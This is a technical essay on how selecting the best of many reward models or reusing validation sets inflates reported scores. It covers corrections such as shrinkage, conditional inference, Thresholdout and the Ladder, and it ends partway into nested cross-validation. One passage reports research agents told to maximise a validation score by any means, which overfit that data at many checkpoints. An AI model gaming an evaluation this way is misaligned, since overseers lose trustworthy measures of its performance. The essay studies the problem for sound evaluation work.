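If a model is truly 70% accurate and is tested on 500 pairs, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/500}$, or 2.05 percentage points. The best of 20 such models will score about 73.8% on average, which overstates its accuracy by 3.8 points.

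| Candidates | Expected highest error, in standard errors | Overstatement in points, independent errors | Overstatement in points, errors correlated at 0.75 | How often the winner's 95% interval contains its true accuracy (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 3.3 | under 1% |

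The overstatement grows slowly as the number of candidates increases, but the usual confidence interval quickly becomes unreliable. Each model's error has a 97.5% chance of staying below 1.96 standard errors. The winner's interval is too high unless all 20 errors stay below that limit, and the probability of that is only $0.975^{20}$, or about 0.60. In simulations from an early draft of *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) also found that ordinary intervals worked reasonably well with two options but could fail badly with 10 or 50.

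The candidates don't have to be separately trained models. Twenty prompts for one automatic judge count as 20 candidates, and so do 20 private variants of a chatbot if the company publishes only the best. Readers can't work out how much the best score is overstated unless they know how many candidates there were.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Reward models tested on the same pairs rarely make independent errors. Models built from similar language models and trained on the same labels tend to get the same pairs wrong, so a test set that happens to suit one suits the others too.

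If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, each error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a part specific to one model. The shared part averages zero and shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which model wins. Only the model-specific parts inflate the winning score, and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the standard error. With a correlation of 0.75, this factor is one half, so the overstatement for the 20 models falls from 3.8 points to 1.9.

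A developer can estimate this without knowing the correlation. If two equally accurate models choose different answers on a fraction $d$ of the $n$ test pairs, the standard deviation of each model's own part of the sampling error is $\sqrt{d/2n}$. Models that are 70% accurate with a correlation of 0.75 disagree on 10.5% of pairs. With 500 test pairs, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.105/1000}$, or 1.02 points, and multiplying by 1.87 gives the same 1.9 points.

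More test pairs also reduce the inflation. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse several models scored on one validation set and show that the winner's excess of correct answers grows with the square root of the number of cases. With twenty independent models, the winner would get about 19 extra correct answers by chance on 500 pairs and 38 on 2,000, so the excess would fall from 3.8 percentage points to 1.9.

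These figures all assume that the candidates are equally good, so the one with the largest error wins. This is the worst case, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the 20. When one model is truly better than the rest, it often wins with a smaller error.

### From postdecision surprise to the optimizer's curse

The problem is older than reward models. The original winner's curse comes from auctions, where the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. J. Richard Harrison and James March described a similar pattern in organisations in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated return should expect to be disappointed, even if her estimates are right on average.

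*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler measured it by expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. For three equally good options whose estimates have a standard error of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85.

*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the original figures for unequal options too low. When the true values of neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. When they are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. For three reward models with true accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% and a standard error of two points, the winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high on average, even though the best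 model would win 73% of the time.

The original figures are close to a different quantity, the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this the global winner's curse. They call the overstatement of the chosen option's own value the selective winner's curse. They show that the selective curse exceeds the global curse by the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In Smith and Winkler's example with a separation of one standard error, the selective curse is 0.54 and the global curse is 0.22, so the regret is 0.32. A developer who publishes a score for the model she releases should correct for the selective curse, because users get that model whether or not it was the best of the three.

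### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the true accuracies are likely to be before anyone sees the scores. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the score's error is also normal, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat v = w\times\text{score}+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

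The weight $w$ on the observed score is close to 1 when the candidates differ greatly and the test is precise, and close to 0 when most of the differences between scores are noise. The result is a shrinkage estimate, like the one Stone applied to batting averages.

Suppose the 20 reward models' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points, and their errors on the 500 pairs are independent. The winner will score 75.3% on average. The weight is $4/(4+4.2)$, or 0.49, so the correction keeps 0.49 of the 5.3 points above the mean and gives 72.6%. The winner's true accuracy also averages 72.6%, so the uncorrected score is 2.7 points too high on average.

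The correction works because, under the prior, each corrected estimate is right on average given the scores. The scores alone determine which model wins, so knowing the winner adds no further information.

When some candidates were tested on more pairs than others, the correction can also change which candidate is chosen. Suppose model A scored 76% on 100 pairs and model B scored 75% on 2,000. With the same prior, the weights are 0.16 for A and 0.79 for B. The corrected estimates are 71.0% for A and 74.0% for B, so B is the better choice even though A scored higher.

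The main objection is that the corrected estimate depends on the prior. For a model that scored 75% on 500 pairs, it is 71.0% if the true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, 72.4% if it is two points and 74.0% if it is four. We can't tell from the score alone which of these is right. In a later version of *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) add that even with a sensible prior, the estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only on average over the situations the prior describes. For any particular set of true values, it may be too high or too low.

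With many candidates, the developer can estimate the prior from the scores themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. Berman and colleagues use the average score as $m$ and estimate $\tau^2$ from how much the scores vary beyond what sampling error would produce. If all the models are equally good, the estimate of $\tau^2$ should be near zero, and the winner's score shrinks almost all the way to the average. But 20 scores give only a rough estimate. In the example above, chance variation of one standard deviation in the spread of the scores would move the weight from 0.49 to as low as about 0.24 or as high as about 0.61. Correlated errors also make the scores more alike, so a developer who subtracts the full sampling variance will underestimate $\tau^2$ and shrink too much.

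The shape of the prior matters too. Andrews and colleagues tested empirical Bayes with the usual normal prior, in simulations based on American data on the later earnings of children from poor families in different neighbourhoods. In each of 50 metropolitan areas, they selected the neighbourhoods with the best estimates. Empirical Bayes reduced the bias but did not remove it. Its 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area. Coverage was worse on average where the true values were further from a normal distribution.

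### Conditioning on having won

Andrews and colleagues' own method needs no prior. It asks how the winner's score would be distributed given that it won.

Suppose the winning reward model scored 74% and the runner-up 73.5%, with independent errors and a standard error of two points. The winner had to beat 73.5%, so its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 73.5% cut off. The method estimates the winner's true accuracy as 68.9%, the value that would make 74% the median of this truncated distribution. Such an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the runner-up had scored 68%, the cut-off would hardly matter, and the estimate would stay at 74%.

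The same reasoning gives confidence intervals, but they can be very wide. In the close race, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 77%, while the ordinary one runs from 70% to 78%. The lower limit is so low because a narrow win is weak evidence against even a very low accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would almost never reach 73.5%, but if it did, it would probably score just above it.

Another approach, projection, widens the intervals of all 20 models until they have a 95% chance of all being correct at once. The winner's interval is then correct at least that often, whichever model wins. It extends about three standard errors on each side, or 68% to 80% here, and is just as wide when the winner is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which applies the conditional method but allows only true accuracies inside a very wide projection interval. In the example it gives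 about 67% to 77%. Its guarantee is weaker because the interval is correct 95% of the time on average over the models that might win, but not necessarily for each possible winner.

In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimates put the selected areas 12.25 income percentiles above the average area where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.27 and the conditional method to 8.19. The 95% intervals were on average 1.13 percentiles wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

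Correcting for selection can also show that selection did not cause a drop in performance. JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts, ran at 13 sites in the 1980s. The best site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500. When the government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations modelled on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the estimate for the winning site was typically nearly $2,000 too high. In the actual data, however, San Jose was so far ahead that their corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. They concluded that the programme's effect was different at the new sites, which for a preference model would be called distribution shift rather than optimism.

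Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the hybrid method relies on normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, and that its interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when the winner is obvious. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a small amount of random noise to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, and selections almost as good as taking the top scores. They suggest leaderboards of AI models as one use.

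### Testing the winner on fresh labels

The simplest remedy is to test only the winner on new labels, which makes the ordinary confidence interval valid again. The method requires no prior and no assumption about how the candidates' errors correlate.

A developer who can't afford new labels can split the ones she has, but her final score will be less precise and she will pick a worse model on average. With 250 pairs for selection and 250 for testing, the standard error of the final score rises from about 2.0 points to 2.9. If the 20 true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, selecting on all 500 pairs gives a model that is 72.6% accurate on average, and selecting on half of them gives 72.1%. The loss can be much larger. In the JOBSTART simulations, selecting on half the data reduced the chosen site's true effect by $514, more than a quarter.

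Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. It swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the two test scores, as in Mosier's method for regression equations. If a different model wins on each half, the average doesn't exactly describe either model.

Berman and colleagues compared these remedies in simulated experiments with two options. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equal or similar. When one option was far better, the uncorrected score was best because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise. The best way to choose an option, rather than estimate its value, was always to use all the data without correction. A developer can therefore use all the labels to select a model and correct the published score separately.

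### When a fitted model supplies the scores

Fresh labels solve the problem when a developer chooses among a handful of reward models, because each model's test accuracy is unbiased before selection. The situation is different when a reward model picks the best of several answers to every prompt and the developer reports that model's own scores for those answers.

Averaging over thousands of prompts does not remove the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains this with a decision tree that has two options in each of many situations. The estimate for the better-looking option is too high on average in every situation, so the average across all situations is also too high.

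*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the same practice in other fields. For example, an analyst might fit a model to past records of refugees and whether they found work, use it to send each new refugee to the city with the best predicted chance of a job, and report the predicted gain in employment. Bastani et al. searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that used a model fitted to data to choose decisions and reported the benefit. Of these, 53 calculated the benefit from a model, including 35 that used the same model they had used to choose the decisions.

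Some of these papers justify the practice, and Bastani and colleagues group the reasons into four conditions:

- The model is accurate on held-out cases, gives stable results when refitted to other samples, and is well calibrated, so that events it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.
- The past decisions were random.
- The type of model is flexible enough to include the true relationship.
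- One sample trains the model that chooses, and a separate sample trains the model that values the choices.

They then construct an example that meets all four conditions, yet the model still predicts a benefit that does not exist. Suppose a refugee's outcome is $bx$ plus noise in either of two cities, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero. Almost everyone in the past went to city B. The analyst fits a ridge regression that allows the effect of $x$ to differ between the cities. With so few people in city A, the analyst can't tell from the data whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B, and the ridge penalty splits the coefficient evenly between a shared effect and one specific to B. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ in city B but predicts only $\tfrac{1}{2}bx$ in city A, where the expected outcome is also $bx$.

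For anyone with a negative $x$, the model predicts that moving to A would halve the disadvantage. If all these people are sent to A, the predicted average gain is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero. The model looks accurate on held-out cases because they also come almost entirely from city B. Training a second model on separate data does not help, because the same penalty splits the coefficient the same way.

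A model that is too simple can fail even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until just before the maximum, where it drops sharply to zero. If the drop begins at 99% of the maximum dose, a straight line fits the data with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst picks the full dose, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the actual benefit is zero.

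To see how large the effect could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, with employment rates set so that no assignment could beat a random one. They trained three types of model on 33,000 artificial refugees and used each to place 1,000 more. The model-based method produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% that published studies had estimated with it. The size of the false gain varied with the type of model and the settings. The simulation shows that this method could have produced the published estimates with no real gain, but not that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates without modeling the outcomes, and these supported real gains.

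### "Medium data" and reward models

The alternative to model-based evaluation is to use real outcomes. If past placements were random with known probabilities, the analyst can keep only the refugees whose actual city matches the model's assignment and weight each one's outcome by one over the probability of that placement. This inverse probability weighting is unbiased, but it discards most of the data. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match.

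Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is therefore greatest with what they call "medium data". With little data, the model is visibly unreliable, and few people would trust its predictions. With a lot of data, the unbiased weighted estimate is precise enough to reveal a false gain. In between, the model passes the usual checks of average accuracy, but the weighted estimate is too noisy to show that a gain is false. The refugee simulation, with about 30,000 past cases, falls in this range.

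Reward models are often in the same position. Tens of thousands of labelled pairs can be enough for good accuracy on held-out pairs, but they contain few examples of the unusual answers that a reward model may score highest. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the reward model's scores add independent errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the top-scoring answer will score 2.5 points above an average answer but be only 1.25 points better. A lead of 2.5 corresponds to being preferred over an average answer 92% of the time, and a lead of 1.25 corresponds to 78%.

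New prompts do not reduce this gap, because the errors come from the reward model. Scoring the chosen answers with a second reward model trained on different labels removes only the errors that the two models don't share. If half of the error variance is common to both, perhaps because both overrate long answers, the second model would give the chosen answers an average score of 1.87, which is still 0.62 too high.

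The reward model's measured accuracy on held-out pairs can be correct, but selection creates a distribution shift because it favors answers that the reward model overrates. The developer needs people to compare the chosen answers with ordinary ones to find out how good they are. She can reuse old ratings only if users saw randomly chosen answers, and only for prompts where the random choice matches the reward model's. With 16 answers per prompt, 1,600 rated prompts would provide about 100 usable ratings.

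## Theory: what happens when a validation set is used again and again

When a developer trains 20 reward models and only then picks the one with the best validation score, that score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. The inflation can be far larger with adaptive reuse, in which the developer uses each score to decide how to build the next model.

Automated development can follow the same pattern. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a program that analyses a model's errors on an evaluation set, plans the next version around them, keeps the version that scores best on that set, and stops when the score levels off. The paper warns that the final model may become specialised to that set, and recommends keeping separate cases for the final score.

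### A majority vote of random guessers

Suppose a validation set contains 1,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with one person's preference. A developer has 100 models that pick answers at random, and she does the following:

1. She scores all 100 models on the validation set.
2. She reverses every model that scored below 50%, so that it now picks the other answer in every pair.
3. She combines the 100 models into one by majority vote, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

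Each guesser's score has a standard error of 1.6 points. Reversing a guesser that scored 49% gives one that scores 51%, so after the second step the average score is about 51.3%. For any one pair, the number of correct votes out of 100 therefore averages 51.3, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new pairs, the guesses are unrelated to anyone's preferences, so the majority is right 50% of the time.

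The best single guesser out of 100 would score about 54%. The vote does better because it combines the little information that each of the 100 scores contains about the labels. The vote also beats changing one guess at a time and watching the score, which would reveal 100 of the 1,000 labels in 100 rounds and reach about 55%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring guessers instead of reversing them. In both versions, the developer creates all the guessers before seeing any score, and only the final vote depends on the results, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the inflation.

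A well-meaning analyst could make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error. She then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them in a voting model. The model scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped either, if the analyst had used the same data to check the features and to test the final model.

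### How fast the error can grow

If a developer fixes $k$ models before she sees any of the $n$ validation labels, a standard inequality limits the chance that any score is far from the truth:

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 pairs and 100 models, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the true accuracies with 95% probability. With 10,000 models the margin is only 8.0 points, because it grows as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ for $k$ models and $n$ pairs.

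The inequality does not apply to a model that the developer designed after seeing scores. To make it apply, we have to count every model she might have built. A score on 1,000 pairs can take 1,001 values, so 100 scores could lead her to any of $1001^{100}$ next models. With that many models, the inequality gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. For $k$ scores on $n$ pairs, the logarithm of the number of possible models is proportional to $k$, so the margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

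The majority vote shows that errors can grow this fast. Its expected score on the validation set is approximately $\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2k/\pi n}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the score exceeds 50% by about $\tfrac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$.

| Random guessers scored on 1,000 pairs | Best single guesser | Majority vote | Either one on new pairs |
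|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

A developer who wants to check ten times as many models without increasing the vote's overstatement needs ten times as many labels. If the models were fixed in advance, a modest increase in labels would be enough.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout labels. She can do whatever she likes with the training set, but learns about the holdout set only from the algorithm's answers. Before she starts, someone chooses a threshold, such as four points, and a budget $B$. For each model she submits, the algorithm then takes these steps:

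1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, to which it has added random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the training score is close to the holdout score, the developer learns only that. The noise provides differential privacy, meaning that changing any single holdout case would barely alter the probabilities of the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that someone who knows the holdout data only through such answers is unlikely to build a model that overfits that data.

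They guarantee that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the model's true accuracy until the budget runs out. The budget limits how many models may overfit the training set, and it can grow almost as fast as the square of the holdout set's size. The total number of models tested can grow exponentially with that size.

But the proof requires a very large holdout set. With the theorem's constants, testing 100 models with a tolerance of five points, a budget of 10 and 95% confidence takes about 55 million pairs. If the 100 models are fixed in advance, the standard inequality requires only about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for practical use. In their simulation, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout cases and less noise than the proof requires, although its answers could be wrong by up to the four-point threshold.

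If a reward model scores 95% on its training pairs and 72% on new ones, the gap exceeds the threshold on every submission, so each submission uses up some of the budget. The theorem allows the first estimate to come from anywhere, so a developer could use a score from an ordinary validation set instead of the training score. She would then use up the budget only once she had started to overfit that set.

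### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder announces a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best:

1. It calculates the new model's accuracy on the holdout set.
2. If this exceeds the best announced score by more than a fixed step, such as one point, it rounds the new score to a multiple of the step and announces it.
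3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

The Ladder works because it limits what an entrant can learn. With a step of five points, the announced score can rise at most about 20 times, however many models she submits. There are therefore far fewer possible sequences of announced scores than with exact scores, and far fewer models that she might build in response. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best announced score grows at most as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even against an entrant who is trying to cheat. No method can do better than $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, which is the rate for models fixed in advance.

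The worst-case guarantee is still loose for small datasets. With 100 submissions and the best choice of step, it allows an error of about 33 points on 1,000 pairs and about 7 points on 100,000 pairs.

In practice the Ladder does much better than that. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the step from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. Two random guessers disagree on half of the 1,000 pairs, so the step in the earlier example would be 2.2 points. Typically only two or three of the 100 guessers would trigger a new announcement, leaving almost nothing to combine in a vote. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 simulated labels, it strongly inflated exact scores. The Ladder's final score was no further off than the best random guesser's score would be by chance.

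The drawback is that when a model fails to set a record, the developer can't tell whether it fell just short or did much worse. She will also often miss small improvements. For example, if a new reward model disagrees with the old one on 10% of 1,000 pairs, the step is one point, and a model that is truly half a point better would pass only about 31% of the time.

The guarantee also assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of holdout cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams at one company share their results, they would count as one entrant with ten accounts.

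*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and code. After each test, the agent receives only the decision on whether the new version replaces the old one. The method divides a fixed probability of error among all possible sequences of decisions, so each test remains valid however the agent uses the earlier results.

### Why the overstatement may be milder in practice

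Few developers use either method. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers published them online. Yet rebuilt image test sets and competition data show much less overstatement than the worst case allows. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which don't apply equally to preference labels.

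Reusing a test set can do less harm when developers test similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation allows developers to test about 257,000 models on 50,000 images before the risk that any score is off by a percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

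Similarity between models also reduces the gain from a majority vote. Suppose 100 reward models give identical answers on 800 of the 1,000 pairs and guess independently on the other 200. Their scores then carry information only about those 200 pairs. Reversing the answers of the lower-scoring half of the models on those pairs and then taking a majority vote raises the score there by 21 points. That is a gain of 4.3 points over all 1,000 pairs, compared with 10 points when the models guess independently on every pair.

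Reward models are probably similar to one another too, but Mania and colleagues measured only image classifiers and left other tasks as an open question. Reward models also have more room to disagree at the accuracies they reach. Two models that are each 97% accurate can disagree on at most 6% of binary labels, while two that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60%. For adaptive reuse, the improved bound requires similarity among all the models a developer might have built, which is hard to check from the ones she did build.

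The overstatement also depends on the number of possible labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with $m$ equally likely labels, and not too many scores, the overstatement is at most about $\sqrt{k/(nm)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A random guess among 1,000 categories is almost always wrong, so its score gives little information about the correct label. On ImageNet, the paper's most effective attack used 5,000 scores on 50,000 images and gained about 3 points. For random guessers on binary preferences, the same ratio of scores to cases gives the 10 points in the earlier example.

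Preference pairs have only two labels, which is the worst case, so they get no protection from this effect. Asking a model to pick the best of eight answers would halve the upper bound. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating $n$ as the number of cases that remain hard after the analyst has used everything she knows, and $m$ as the number of plausible labels for those cases. Many preference pairs are hard because people disagree about them.

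The remaining explanation is that developers don't search for ways to exploit the labels. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who only checks whether her latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. This habit could protect preference labels as well as any others, but only if developers keep to it. A developer who merges the reward models with the best validation scores, or drops training data whenever the score rises, uses more information than the Ladder would reveal.

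Automated agents can search much more aggressively. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested research agents based on Anthropic's Claude on eight datasets, including one for reward modelling. When the agents were given the validation data and told to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These conditions were deliberately extreme, so the figure does not describe ordinary use, but it does show that agents can lose their restraint when their instructions change.

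Only two of the three explanations, similarity and restraint, can help with binary preferences, and neither is guaranteed to. A developer who has reused her validation set heavily needs fresh labels to measure how much the score has risen by chance.

### Whether model judges can replace fresh labels

Fresh human labels are expensive, so a developer might ask another language model to judge new pairs. The judge's labels are new, but they contain the judge's errors. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 72%. If their errors are independent, the reward model will agree with the judge on only 61% of pairs. If their errors overlap, the figure could be as high as 97%.

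A small number of human labels can correct this bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study a method called prediction-powered inference. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the person on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s_i$ be the same for the judge. With $n$ pairs that both have labelled and $N$ more that only the judge has labelled, the estimate is

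$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\tilde s_i)$$

The first term is the judge's score on the large set, and the second corrects it by the average difference on the small set. The estimate is unbiased, but its precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $s$ and $\tilde s$. With the best weighting and unlimited judge labels, $n$ human labels give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels would without the judge. In the example with independent errors, $\rho^2$ is 0.15, so 1,000 human labels become equivalent to about 1,180.

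Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no scores, no other unbiased method that ignores the content of the prompts can do better. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

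For reward models, the limit is often stricter. Their formula for the correlation implies that the factor can't exceed 1.5, a saving of one third, when the reward model has 75% accuracy and the judge is no more accurate. Reaching even 1.5 would require a judge that never agrees with the reward model when the reward model is wrong.

The limit is looser when the judge is better than the model under test. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's errors, the maximum factor is $2/\epsilon$. A judge might have this advantage in some tasks, such as those where checking an answer is easier than producing one. The advantage is harder to get with reward models, because their task is to predict people's choices, and a developer with a much better judge could use it as the reward model. Sampling different kinds of prompts separately may also help somewhat, although Dorner and colleagues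 rarely found savings above a factor of two that way.

Their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 gave similar results. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations, the best possible factor stayed below two for every chatbot. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two when strong models judged a much weaker one. When the judge gave its confidence as a probability, the factor rose but stayed below two for the strongest models. They prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with judges that give probabilities.

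Which pairs people label also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which models people compare next. A reliable ranking needs less random sampling when the judge is better, but it always needs some.

The human labels must also be fresh. Suppose the developer applies the simple correction to the majority vote of random guessers and reuses the 1,000 validation pairs as her human labels. The vote agrees with people on 60% of those pairs and with a 72% accurate judge on 54.4%. On new pairs, it agrees with the judge 50% of the time. The corrected estimate is $50+(60-54.4)$, or 55.6%, so 5.6 of the original 10 percentage points of overstatement remain.

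## Simulations and resampling studies in which the true score is known

The simplest simulations that measure how much a score is overstated use pure noise, on which no model can beat chance. Other studies use real labels, set aside a large number of them, and treat the model's score on those as the true score.

### Screening predictors on noise

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and treated one column as the outcome. He regressed it on the other 50 columns, kept the predictors with p-values below 25%, and fitted a new regression to the same rows using only those predictors. Freedman ran the simulation ten times. Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in a blog post, *Freedman's paradox* (2017).

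The regression on all 50 predictors had an average R squared of 0.50, as expected with 50 noise predictors and 100 rows. The adjusted R squared is therefore about zero, and the overall significance test gave an average p-value of 0.50. After screening, R squared fell to 0.31, but the average p-value fell to 0.011, which made the equation look convincing.

About 12 or 13 predictors should survive the screening. If the analyst had chosen that many in advance, R squared would have been about 0.13. The adjusted R squared allows for the predictors kept in the final equation but not for those discarded, so it gives 0.21. Even the stricter Stein–Darlington formula gives 0.09. A developer would make the same mistake if she listed 50 features of chatbot answers, kept the ones that best predicted 100 ratings, and reported how well they fit those same ratings.

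Selection also exaggerates effects that are real but weak. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, simulated 40 cases and a predictor with a true coefficient of 0.05. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. When it kept this predictor, the estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, because the predictor was selected only in samples that exaggerated its effect. In a separate simulation with 20 noise predictors, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time. Averaging over all possible regressions, with more weight on those that fit better for the number of predictors they used, raised this to about 95%. It also reduced the estimate of the weak effect to 0.031.

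### Steps left outside cross-validation

Cross-validation protects against this overstatement only if every step that uses the labels happens inside it. Medical researchers often had this problem in the early 2000s, when they had measurements of thousands of genes from only a few dozen patients. It arises when researchers pick the most predictive genes using all the patients, then cross-validate only the classifier that uses those genes.

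Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan warned in 2002 against using all the patients to pick genes before cross-validation. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) cites them and others for the finding that this shortcut can give error rates close to zero even when the two groups of patients do not differ at all. With 6,000 noise genes and 40 patients, about six genes will have a correlation with the group labels above 0.5 or below −0.5. Those genes were picked using data from every patient, including the one left out for testing, so they tend to classify that patient correctly too.

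Varma and Simon then tested whether tuning alone causes a bias. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 6,000 noise genes and 20 patients in each of two groups. One classifier, shrunken centroids, compares a patient with the average profile of each group, and its tuning parameter pulls those profiles toward the overall average. The other, a support vector machine, draws a boundary between the groups and has two tuning parameters. It used only three genes, which they selected again in every round of cross-validation. For each dataset, they chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new cases.

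The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, while the true error was 50%. Reporting the tuned result therefore overstated accuracy by an average of 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points, respectively. It overstated accuracy by more than 20 points in 22% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and 25% for the support vector machine.

Varma and Simon explain why this should happen with any form of cross-validation. If $k$ settings are equally good and their estimated errors vary independently, the lowest estimate falls below the true error with probability $1-(1/2)^k$, which is 99.9% for ten settings. They add that chance lowers the smallest estimate by less when the estimates are less noisy, as with the .632 bootstrap, although such methods can themselves be biased.

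### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating the tuning as part of the training. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that it is the same as the second layer of left-out cases that Stone described in 1974. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs and wants to choose among 20 settings for a reward model:

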